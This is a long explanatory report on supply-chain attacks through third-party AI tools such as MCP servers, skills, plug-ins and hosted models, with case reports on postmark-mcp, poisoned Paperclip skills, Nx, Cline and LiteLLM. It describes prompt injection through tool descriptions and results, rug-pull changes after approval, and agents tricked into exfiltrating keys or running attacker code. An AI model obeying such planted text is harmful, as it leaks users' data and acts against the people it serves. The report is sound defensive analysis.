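# Supply-chain attacks through third-party AI tools, and what a provider's track record says about the risk

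## What third-party AI tools are and what a provider's record consists of

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a supplier the victim trusts. Before modern AI, attackers were already slipping malicious code into popular software packages, so that everyone who installed the package also installed the code. AI agents have introduced a new set of suppliers. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email.

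A third-party AI tool is anything an agent uses that comes from outside the user's organisation. The term covers callable functions, written instructions, whole coding assistants and the language model itself. The provider is the person or company that publishes, hosts or updates the tool. One tool often has several providers, since its code, its hosting and the packages it depends on may each come from a different person or company.

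Few users can check a tool's code line by line, so many rely on what they know about its provider. A company whose products have passed years of security tests without a serious failure looks like a safer choice than an unknown one. How much safer is harder to judge, and depends first on how these tools work and who can alter them.

### How an agent uses a tool

Suppose an AI office assistant at a small company has an email tool that reads and sends messages and a file tool that opens documents on the shared drive. This morning, the company added a document-lookup tool from an outside provider to search a library of contracts. An employee asks the assistant to find the renewal date of a supplier's contract and email the date to the accountant.

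The application first requests a list of what each tool's server offers. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. The application places these entries in the model's context (the text the model works from), next to the employee's request. The model picks the lookup tool and writes a call with the supplier's name as the argument. The application sends the call, receives the result and adds it to the context. The model reads the date in the result, picks the email tool and writes the message. At each step, the model only produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the tool.

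In late 2024 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for this exchange. An MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the user's application lists and calls them. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, which gives an idea of the scale, though not the number of users.

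The tool's description and its results both reach the model as the provider wrote them. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of twelve widely used ways of connecting a model to tools and found no deliberate defence against malicious descriptions in any of them. The model therefore reads the lookup provider's words in the same context as the employee's. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text from an outside source as instructions.

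The Model Context Protocol specification also lets a server's list of tools change over time, and it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. In practice, a human often doesn't review each call. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, now starts interactive terminal sessions in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a separate model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

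### Who can change a tool after installation

Third-party AI tools come in five main kinds that differ a good deal in how much a user can see and who can alter them later.

| Kind | Where it runs | Who can change it later | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local package | The user's machine | The maintainer, through a new release | The installed code |
| Remote server | The provider's machines | The provider, at any time | Descriptions, arguments and results |
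| Skill | Wherever the agent runs | Whoever controls the source of updates | All instructions and scripts |
| Plug-in | Often a mixture | The publisher, and the provider of any remote server inside it | A list of parts, and the local files |
| Hosted model | The provider's machines | The provider, at any time | Inputs and outputs |

A local package gives the user the most control because the files sit on the user's disk and the user can pin the tool to one checked version, so that it cannot change unnoticed. Without pinning, a fresh installation may bring in new code. Version numbers are also less helpful for AI tools than for other software. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, that many AI projects use build numbers or a moving "latest" tag, which defeats scanners that match versions against lists of known flaws.

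With a remote server, the user can pin only the description. Anthropic's *Connector verification* page warns that the developer of a connector (Anthropic's name for a link to an MCP server) can change its tools at any time, and that Anthropic does not run third-party servers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, controls the tools in its directory somewhat more tightly. According to its *Upload and submit your plugin* guide, OpenAI scans each hosted server daily, allows eligible updates once they pass automated checks, and keeps the approved description in use when it holds back a change.

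However, the code that answers a call can change even when the tool's description is fixed. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, an earlier version of the process locked the tool list at submission but still sent calls to the developer's live server. If the lookup tool is a remote server, its provider could rewrite the search without changing the name and description the office sees. Altering a tool that was harmless when checked is called a change after approval, or a "rug pull" in security slang.

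A skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines it as a folder with one required text file. At startup, the agent reads every skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per skill. It loads the full instructions when it decides to use the skill, and opens scripts and reference files only when it needs them. A user can read the whole folder beforehand, but if the skill sends the agent to an outside page for further instructions, that page can change while the folder stays the same. Anthropic (2026) bans both this practice and hidden or encoded instructions from its directories.

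Plug-ins bundle several of these things. One installation in Claude Code can add skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Anthropic notes that everything in the bundle runs with the user's own permissions. The software company Red Hat (2026) observes that a skill may invoke a command that calls a script that reaches a server, though the user agreed only to the installation. Users can usually see a list of the parts before installing, but Anthropic says that plug-ins from local or custom marketplaces may show only a notice that the components will become known at installation. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plug-ins from most official marketplaces but not from third-party ones. The plug-ins most likely to change without any action by the user therefore come from the sources the user has most reason to trust. Automatic updates speed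 up the delivery of security fixes, but would do the same for a malicious update.

A hosted model is a language model that runs on the provider's computers. Providers announce some changes to their models. OpenAI, for example, publishes shutdown dates and emails the customers affected. Other changes are hard for users to detect. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a host can serve a compressed or retrained variant without telling users, either to save money or to alter the model's behaviour. They also note that users lack access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

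Resellers add another party. *KBF* (2026) presents a way to audit relays, which are resellers that charge for a named model and control which model answers. The method compares a relay's answers with those of the official service, on questions chosen to tell models apart. Across 16 hosted models, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a cheating relay money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 control runs. Behaviour alone can therefore expose some changes, but because the method uses the official service as its reference, it can check resellers but not the model's maker.

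### Where users find tools

A registry is a public catalogue from which people install tools, skills or software packages. Some registries scrutinise their listings less than the name suggests. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official MCP registry, still in preview, stores records that point to a package or web address rather than the code itself. It checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name, but leaves security scanning to others. Its moderation policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

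According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody can edit a version's record in the registry after publication. The record can name a particular release of a package, but for a remote server it fixes only the address, and the provider still controls what runs there.

### Three ways a tool comes to do harm

The provider may be malicious. In the office example, someone builds a working contract search to get it installed, and either hides an attack in it from the start or adds one later.

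An honest provider may be compromised. For example, an attacker could steal the password of an employee at the lookup company, or break into the system that builds its software, and then send out a harmful update under the company's name. The company may not find out until after others have.

The tool may also have a flaw that an outsider exploits. For example, the lookup tool might pass search terms to the operating system without checking them, which would let an attacker write a query that runs a command on the server. Yang and colleagues stress that an MCP server is ordinary code with ordinary faults like this one, and that attackers can now reach it through a new protocol. This category also includes a lookup tool that accurately returns a contract in which a third party has planted instructions for the model, although the agent that obeys them is at least as much at fault.

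*Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), describes all three: developers who publish deceptive servers or alter them after installation, attackers who tamper with installers and updates, and servers with weak authentication or excessive privileges. The result may look the same to the office in each case, with contracts in the wrong hands, but the causes differ and so does the relevant evidence. Well-written code doesn't prove that a developer has good intentions, and neither good code nor good intentions protect against a stolen password.

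### What goes into a provider's record

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Red teaming is the broadest form, in which testers act as attackers and use any method the exercise allows. The provider's own staff, a hired firm or independent researchers may do it. The flaws they can find depend on which part of the system they test. Yang and colleagues divide an agent system into infrastructure, tools, agent behaviour and model, and test each differently. They check infrastructure against more than 1,400 fixed rules for known flaws, use AI-led code review for MCP servers and skills, hold hostile conversations with a running agent, and give the model a large set of trick prompts. Passing one of these tests doesn't show that the system would pass the others, so knowing that a provider passed its red-team test is of little use without knowing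 which test it was.

A penetration test is narrower. Hired testers try to break into the provider's systems, usually within limits the provider has agreed to. The provider often keeps the full report confidential.

Benchmark scores come mostly from academic groups and security companies. They run a fixed set of attacks and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, tested 18 models in 45 scenarios with malicious tools and found success rates from 0.4% to 49.7%, depending on the model. These rates measure how well a model resists a malicious tool, so they belong in the record of the model's provider. They don't show whether any particular tool is malicious.

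In a bug bounty, a provider pays outside researchers who report flaws. The provider decides what counts as a flaw, as does any company that receives reports from outsiders. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about malicious tool descriptions to four vendors, and the vendors rejected all five. A history with few accepted reports may therefore reflect sound software or a narrow idea of what the company is responsible for.

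Certifications come from outside auditors whom the provider pays. Anthropic, for example, points Claude Code users to its SOC 2 Type 2 report and its ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period, while an ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security. Both documents concern Anthropic's own organisation. On the same page, the company says it checks connectors against its listing criteria but "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server".

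Directory labels give less assurance than a certificate but more than a shop's stock check. Anthropic marks a connector "Verified" after reviewing it for quality and security, "Community" if it has passed only automated checks, and "Custom" if the user added it without any review. Since Anthropic also says it does not audit MCP servers, the review behind "Verified" must be less thorough than an audit. OpenAI checks the publisher's identity and control of the domain, scans the tools, and has a team review the submission. For plug-ins that connect to a server, it also asks the developer to write five test cases in which the plug-in should work and three in which it should not act.

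Time in use is the only part of the record that nobody produces deliberately. It accumulates as people use the tool without finding a problem, so its value as evidence depends on whether they would have noticed one. The last part of the record is how the provider handled past incidents, including how quickly it found the problem, what it told users and what it repaired. Much of this information comes from the provider, with corrections from researchers, customers and the press.

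A clean record means that no one has found a serious failure during a series of adversarial evaluations and a period of use. Serious failures may still have gone undetected, because the provider commissions or shapes much of the evidence and most of it concerns earlier versions of the tool.

People already rely on such records, and the protocol allows this. A tool can carry a label such as "read-only", but the protocol does not ensure that the label is accurate. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes the designers' compromise. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted hints by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. The compromise leaves open how much weight a given history deserves.

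The office might have to choose between two lookup tools with the same features and the same access to its files, one from a company with four years of clean tests and the other from a company nobody has tested. It would then need to decide how much less likely the first tool is to do serious harm in the coming year. That difference may vary depending on whether the harm would come from a dishonest provider, a compromised one or a flaw in the code.

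## How one bad tool can harm the whole agent

Suppose the office picks one of the two lookup tools and it turns out to be harmful. The tool only searches contracts, but it could return a wrong renewal date or let its provider learn which suppliers the company uses. The office could also lose much more, because the same agent handles its email and files.

Harm can spread from a bad tool by six routes. Text from the tool can mislead the model before a task starts or during it, and can change how the agent uses its other tools. The tool's code can act directly on the user's computer. A hosted service can keep whatever it receives. Stolen passwords, stored notes and published work can carry the damage past the end of the session. Attacks through text fail if the model ignores the text, which the most resistant models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests nearly always did. But ignoring the text can't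 stop malicious code that runs outside the model, or a provider that copies its customers' data.

### Text the model reads before any task

The lookup tool's description enters the model's context when the assistant starts up. If the provider has hidden instructions in the description, they are in the context before the first request arrives and remain there for later requests, including ones that have nothing to do with contracts.

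Asking the user to approve each call to the lookup tool doesn't help, because the text takes effect without a call. *Jumping the line* (2025), an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, compares this to an alarm that switches on once the burglars are inside. The model can also carry information between tools that have no direct connection. For example, a malicious server could get the model to send the attacker any program code it sees.

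The provider can also write text in the schema, where each argument can have its own description. The model reads these descriptions as it fills in the call. For example, the description of an argument meant for a supplier's name could lead the model to add other documents as well. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP, that the protocol doesn't validate either kind of description. Many applications don't show users the full text, as Gaire and colleagues note, so the employee may have approved a tool based only on its name and a one-line summary.

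*TRUSTDESC* (2026), a paper on preventing tool poisoning, separates explicit attacks, which put malicious instructions in a tool's description, from implicit attacks, which use only slanted wording to make the model prefer the attacker's tool to equivalent ones. An implicit attack brings the attacker traffic, or money if the tool charges for each call, and it can work even when the user has named the tool they want. Implicit attacks are hard to distinguish from advertising, because honest providers also write descriptions to get their tools picked.

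### Text that arrives during the task

The lookup tool's answers enter the context while the agent is working. A malicious provider can add instructions to an answer, and can target just one customer or one kind of search. *SEAL* (2026), a study of poisoned tools that act on a trigger, observes that much earlier research relied on conspicuous attacks and neglected those that activate only under certain conditions.

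An outsider can also use this route without any control over the provider. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with nearly the same three tools as the office. A user asks an assistant for recent social media posts on a topic, and one of the posts contains text written for AI assistants. The model treats that text as part of its task. It uses the file tool to open a settings file that holds access keys, then uses the email tool to send the contents to the attacker. The user still gets the posts they asked for. The attacker didn't need to break into anything or know what was on the user's computer, and all three tools worked as designed.

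Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to two weaknesses in MCP systems. First, nothing separates the text an agent retrieves from the text that determines its next tool call. Second, once the agent starts using a series of tools, nothing limits each tool to the access the task needs. As a result, a source that can only supply text can still cause an action through another tool.

In the office, the planted text would be in a contract, so the lookup company's clean record would be weak evidence against this kind of harm. It would be more useful to know who can add documents to the library.

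### How one tool's text changes the use of another

A poisoned tool can do damage without running. *MCP-ITP* (2026) presents an automated way to write descriptions for such tools. Each description has two parts. The first draws the model's attention by making the poisoned tool look equivalent to a genuine tool that suits the user's request. The second steers the model towards a harmful call to a different, legitimate tool. One language model keeps rewriting the second part, while another checks whether the result looks malicious and a third judges how well it works. If someone did this to the office, the log would show calls to the email and file tools and none to the lookup tool, so an investigator who started from the log could easily blame the wrong provider.

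A malicious tool can also offer help that a legitimate tool seems to need. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) demonstrates this with a real YouTube search tool that expects its input as a comma-separated list. The paper's malicious tool offered to prepare the list, and agents called it just before the search. It prepared the list but also sent each query to a server, which could replace a search about a particular presidential candidate with a search for scandals about that candidate.

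Li and colleagues distinguish between harvesting, in which the malicious tool collects data that other tools have produced, and polluting, in which it alters what they receive or return. A polluting tool can change the question if it runs before the honest tool, or the answer if it runs afterwards. A "date checker" installed alongside the office's lookup tool could read every contract date the lookup tool returned and change a few. The accountant would then get a false date even though the lookup provider had done nothing wrong.

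The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious tool's description led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. The malicious server had shown a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use.

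### Code on the user's machine

If the lookup tool is a local package, a malicious provider can cause harm without manipulating the model. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers were usually local programs. The application starts the program, which may run with the same privileges as the application. MCP's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can run any code once the user has run it. The policy also warns that the local connection is not a sandbox, so it does not limit what the server can reach. The project treats this as intended behaviour, not a vulnerability.

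Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker can put a harmful command in the settings that start the server, or hide harmful code in the server itself. That code can run as soon as the server starts or only when the agent calls the tool. Either way, the lookup package could open any file that the employee's account can open, even if the office never gave the agent a file tool.

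*MalTool* (2026) shows how an attacker might hide such code. The study added malicious functions to real tools from three public directories, keeping each tool's interface and intended behavior. These functions stole local data, collected or misused passwords and keys, or put false records in databases. A user would not find the attack by reading a tool's description, because the harmful part is in the code. They might also miss it in a trial run, because the tool still does its job.

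### What a hosted tool or model receives

A remote lookup server can't open files on the employee's disk by itself, but it receives every search. Over a year, the searches alone would show which suppliers the office uses and which contracts it is thinking about renewing. A rival supplier would like to know this. The provider could store all of it while the tool worked perfectly, and the office would have no technical way to find out.

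Li and colleagues note that a malicious tool can take only data relevant to its stated purpose, process it as advertised and secretly keep a copy. Rules that stop an agent from sending irrelevant data would not catch such a tool.

The provider of a hosted model usually sees far more of an office's data than the provider of a lookup tool. The model needs the employee's request, the tool descriptions and whatever contracts and emails the agent has opened so far to choose its next step, so all of that goes to the company that runs the model. A reseller between the office and the model's maker sees the same material and can also change the replies, including the tool calls in them. The office's choice of model provider may therefore be riskier than its choice of lookup tool, though a large model company also has more to lose if customers catch it misusing their data.

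### Damage that outlasts the session

Removing the lookup tool stops it from receiving new searches but may leave earlier damage in place. Many agents keep notes or saved conversations between sessions. If the tool's instructions get into those notes, the agent will read them again in later sessions. Gaire and colleagues describe how such material can spread between tasks, and between users when agents share stored information.

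An agent often holds access tokens, digital keys that let it use a service on someone's behalf. A stolen token also works until it expires or the service cancels it, and according to the NSA, the core MCP specification sets no requirements for either. If several services accept the same token without checking which one it was meant for, an attacker who breaks into one service can use the token to enter the others, according to Model Context Protocol.

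The agent can also spread hidden instructions through its own output. If the office assistant saves a summary containing them to the shared drive, a colleague's assistant may open the file and follow them. The NSA warns about chains in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Shaikh and Montaruli cite an earlier demonstration of a worm that spread between AI applications without anyone clicking on anything.

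The consequences are worse when the victim publishes software. An attacker who steals a developer's publishing key can release harmful updates, and a compromised coding agent can add harmful code to a product that the developer then unknowingly releases. In both cases the attack reaches the victim's customers, who will judge the update by the reputation the developer earned before the attack.

### Why the agent's permissions matter more than the tool's

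The table below lists what a malicious lookup provider could reach in the office if the tool is a remote server, the model follows the provider's hidden text, and nobody stops the calls.

| Tools the agent holds | What the provider can obtain | What the provider can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup only | Searches and the rest of the conversation | False dates and contract terms |
| Lookup and files | The above, plus documents on the shared drive | False answers tailored to real documents |
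| Lookup and email | Searches, the conversation and the mailbox | Messages from the employee's account |
| Lookup, files and email | All of this | Messages from the employee's account that draw on real contracts |

The lookup tool and its permissions are the same in every row. If the agent has all three tools, the provider could make it email the accountant from a colleague's address, cite the correct contract and ask for payment to a new bank account. If the tool is a local package, the danger is greater than the table shows, because the package's code can reach the employee's files no matter which tools the agent has.

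Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. Here the deputy is the agent, which opens the files using the employee's permissions, so its request passes the file system's permission checks.

The March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog also argues that the risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. It lists three abilities that together allow data theft: reading private data, taking in untrusted content and sending information out. Whether a tool that searches email is safe therefore depends on what else the agent can do. An agent with unrestricted access to the command line is always at risk, because a single planted instruction can be enough to cause harm.

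A malicious lookup provider can receive stolen files through its own tool, because the agent sends it a message with every search. An outsider who plants text in a contract needs another way to get the files out, such as the email tool. Taking email away from the agent would therefore block many outsiders but would not stop the provider from collecting documents.

Microsoft (2026) describes such an attack, based on techniques that it says appeared against a growing range of business agents in 2026. A finance team's agent can search a database of approved suppliers, use email and call an outside service that checks bank details. The team approves the service without a separate security review. Later, a developer leaves the tool's name and visible summary alone but changes its description, adding instructions for the agent to gather 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next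 check. When an analyst asks an ordinary question about a supplier, the agent follows these instructions. The service returns a plausible answer and passes the invoice summary to the attacker. Default security settings may raise no alarm, because the database query uses the analyst's own permissions and the outgoing call goes to an approved address.

In Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, the underlying fault is that an agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes. An agent that may read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. The survey proposes to allow an action only when

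(trust in the agent's beliefs × trust in its intentions) ÷ risk of the action ≥ a chosen threshold.

Suppose opening a contract has a risk score of 0.4 and both trust scores are 0.9. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or about 2. If the agent then reads a suspicious search result, trust in its beliefs might fall to 0.3, and the ratio would drop to about 0.7. With a threshold of 1, the system would allow the first request and refuse the second, whereas an agent with fixed permissions would open the contract both times. The scores are hard to find, since a system that could reliably detect when an agent's beliefs had gone wrong would already have solved much of the problem.

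Shi and colleagues also prove that no checker can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever try to exceed its permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates another program and deletes protected files only if that program stops. A checker that worked for every agent could then tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Permissions are still useful because they can block an action without anyone predicting whether the agent will try it. If the office assistant has no email tool and no other way to send messages, it can't email the contracts to a stranger.

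### What differs from an ordinary software package

A harmful local tool poses much the same risk as a malicious software package, because both run code with the user's permissions. The package is more dangerous in one respect, since its code runs regardless of what a model does.

The main novelty is that the harmful part of a tool may be plain language, such as a description that quietly redirects an agent. A scanner that looks for suspicious code will not detect it. One model may follow a sentence that another ignores, so testing a tool with one model gives only limited assurance about using it with another. The office could therefore become more exposed by changing its model, even if its tools stay the same.

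Shen and colleagues say that this kind of attack has no direct equivalent in classical software security, which seems a little strong because it resembles SQL injection. In that decades-old attack on databases, someone types a command into a field meant for data and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. A language model takes in both as text and can't reliably tell them apart, so it can't be protected the same way.

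Remote tools can also change without a new version. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, points out that the operator can even put such a change on a timer, while an update to a local package at least gives the user a chance to inspect it, though few do. Model Context Protocol (2025) let servers declare that they would notify clients when their tool lists changed, and since July 2026 servers also indicate how long a client may reuse its copy of the list, according to Model Context Protocol. These features keep the list current but don't show whether the new text is safe.

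Gaire and colleagues report four causes of harmful changes to a tool after approval. The provider can alter the server's behaviour, nobody continuously checks that the tool is still the same, a change does not trigger a new approval request, and users already trust the tool. That trust is a problem for anyone who relies on a provider's record. After four years of good service, the office is more likely to leave the tool connected and less likely to reread its description, which helps an attacker who has just taken over the provider's account.

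### How researchers classify the attacks

Researchers have produced several lists of attacks on MCP, and the lists differ in length mainly because they divide the subject in different ways. Shaikh and Montaruli have 25 classes, based on the underlying cause and the point where the attacker's text enters. Shen and colleagues have 38 threats, which they sort into five groups by the kind of remedy needed:

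- misleading text in tool names and descriptions
- instructions planted in outside content
- false identities and compromised suppliers
- excessive access and agents that drift from the user's goal
- data theft and wasted resources

The list includes a threat only if there is evidence that someone has carried it out, in a laboratory or in actual use. It therefore shows which attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

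*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into six layers: the model, the application, the client software, the server, the network connection and the registry or supply chain. For each attack, it identifies the layer that could stop it first and another that could act as a fallback. This helps interpret a provider's record, because many of the attacks are outside the provider's control. The lookup company can secure its server and its updates, but it can't control whether the office's application lets one tool's text influence another.

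The lists of attacks are also still growing. Shaikh and Montaruli count seven of their 25 classes as entirely new, including descriptions that refer to other tools and instructions that take effect only after a trigger. If the lookup company's four years of clean tests began in 2022, the early tests predate MCP, and the recent ones may have left out attacks that researchers had not yet described.

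## Case reports: tools and providers that failed, and the records they had

Reports of attacks show what users could have known about a provider just beforehand. In six cases from 2025 and 2026, the provider or whoever discovered the attack later described it in detail. In two cases, the attacker published the tool and kept it harmless until people had installed it. In the other four, an attacker took over an honest project's releases. Two of those projects, Nx and TanStack, make general programming tools, but AI products install such packages just as other software does.

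### Tools that were harmless at first

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other companies' software, offers an MCP server that lets an AI assistant send messages. The code was on GitHub, where developers share their work, but Postmark says it had not published the server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with the username "phanpak" uploaded a copy to npm as postmark-mcp on 15 September 2025. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address.

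If the office had used this as its email tool, a stranger would have received every contract and invoice the assistant sent. The employees would have noticed nothing, because the emails also reached their intended recipients.

Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the tool's first fifteen versions worked as promised and that its developer appeared to be a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had many legitimate projects. The Hacker News counted 31 other packages under the same account. Koi warns that such a tool can behave well for months before turning malicious, but going by the dates above, this one was clean for only two days. A developer can publish fifteen versions in an afternoon, so a user would have learned more from the date of the first upload than from the version number.

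Koi speculates that an honest developer ran into money trouble or accepted an offer, while Postmark believes that an impostor built up trust on purpose. Postmark's explanation seems more likely, because the two-day gap left little time for an honest developer to turn malicious and the package used Postmark's name from the start.

Nobody knows how much email the developer collected. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from roughly 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Only the download count is a measurement, and Koi, which sells software that blocks such packages, admits that the rest is guesswork. Koi's scanner flagged the new version, and the news was public before the end of September. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept forwarding their users' email.

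In July 2026 an attacker did much the same with skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a copy of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills. The attacker put the copy on GitHub on 2 July under a name close to the original's. By 5 July its skills were on skills.sh, a public directory run by the software company Vercel. They were still identical to the real ones, and one already showed 2,264 installs, which seems high for a three-day-old copy.

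On 11 July the attacker added a new setup guide to the skills, with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker described this step as part of the supported way to install Paperclip. The skills reached eighth place on the directory's trending list that day. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program searched 127 places for passwords, cloud keys and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent whatever it found to the attacker.

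Zenity Labs came across the skills late on 1 August, three weeks after the change. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing about them. By then the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs. The number of victims is unknown and could be far lower, because that total covers several related skills and may count the same person many times.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python. Both contained a version of the same password-stealing program, yet defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This may be partly because more people watch PyPI for malware. The harmful part was also easier to find there because it was code inside the package. In the skills, the main files described ordinary tasks, and the harmful part was a few lines in a secondary document that an agent opened only when it needed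 to install or start Paperclip.

A week without complaints was therefore much weaker evidence of safety on skills.sh than on PyPI. Malicious skills also appeared on ClawHub, another marketplace, where Koi found hundreds of them.

### Honest projects with a flaw in their release system

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. Like many projects, it uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically when something happens in a project, such as an outsider proposing a change. One of Nx's jobs published new versions to npm, using a token that let anyone who had it publish under Nx's name.

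On 21 August 2025 the nx team added a job that printed the title of each proposed change. An outsider could put a command in the title, and the job would run it. Someone pointed this out publicly about six hours later. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the job within half an hour. But older branches of the code still contained it, according to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), a database entry that reproduces the project's own advisory. On 24 August an attacker apparently used one of these branches to start an altered version of the publishing job, which sent out the npm token.

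Harmful versions of Nx appeared on npm two days later and stayed there for about four hours. A user reported them after two hours, but no one on the team saw the message for almost ninety more minutes. Some victims had no projects that used Nx, but they had an Nx extension in their code editor. The extension installed the newest version of Nx in the background to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the attacker's code.

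The code collected passwords and keys and posted them publicly under the victims' own GitHub accounts. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. An attacker then used leaked tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first leaks. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations, and most said they had not known the attack had affected them.

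The attacker also tried to use the victims' AI coding assistants. The harmful code looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the computer and prompted them to list files that might contain secrets. About half of the victims had at least one of these assistants, but Wiz found that the approach succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Sometimes the model refused, and often it searched only Nx's own folder, so the code that didn't rely on the assistants did most of the damage.

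Nx had a better record than most projects. *S1ngularity*, the company's own account by Strumpflohner, mentions frequent audits for its SOC 2 certification and required review of every change. Maintainers needed a second factor to log in. Recent versions also carried provenance attestations, signed statements of where and how software was built. The harmful versions had none, which helped the team work out that they hadn't come from its build system. But npm accepts packages without attestations, so users still installed them.

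The attacker used the flaw in Nx's release system three days after it was introduced. An auditor who examined the system on 20 August could have correctly given it a clean report, because the flaw did not exist yet.

In December 2025, the developers at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, set up a job in which Claude read each new problem report on GitHub and could run commands. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write a report whose title tricked Claude into running the attacker's code. The job had no permission to publish, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly release job, which held the publishing keys. An attacker could plant files in that storage for the release job to load.

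The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until he went public on 9 February, and then the team removed the job within thirty minutes. The team also tried to replace the exposed keys, but it deleted the wrong npm token, and the page it used to check its work showed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the token the team had missed to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

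That version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity, which counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that the users had not asked for. Rizwan says that no malicious code reached anyone, whereas OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) classifies the release as malicious. They agree about what the release did, and the label matters little when judging Cline's security, because the attacker chose something fairly harmless but could have put anything in the release.

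Cline's developers received a private written report of a serious flaw, which stayed out of the company's public record for 39 days. Anyone choosing a coding assistant in January would therefore have seen a clean record. Knowing how quickly Cline answered such reports would have been more useful. The company says it is now setting up a formal process with deadlines for answering them.

### A security scanner that let the attacker in

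LiteLLM gives developers a single interface to many companies' language models, so a computer that runs it is likely to hold access keys for several of them. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two harmful versions on PyPI. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its own checks. They say the company had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version. A compromised copy therefore ran inside LiteLLM's build system, where it could read the passwords for publishing new releases.

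PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the versions searched for, including cloud keys, database passwords and secrets in the computer's settings. Some people received these versions without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because the image pins the packages it depends on, a precaution the company had not taken for its own scanner.

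Forty minutes was long enough to do serious harm. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a major data breach. The company supplies training data to AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. Mercor has some interest in not appearing to be the only victim, but an attack on a package as widely used as LiteLLM could plausibly have reached that many.

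LiteLLM's website had advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a press report that a company named Delve had handled the earlier certification work. Delve was already responding to an anonymous post about its practices. It denied issuing fake reports and said that independent auditors write the final ones. After the attack, LiteLLM announced that it would seek both certifications again. It is hard to say whether a stricter audit would have caught the unpinned scanner, but users who saw the certificates on the website had no easy way to find out how much work had gone into them.

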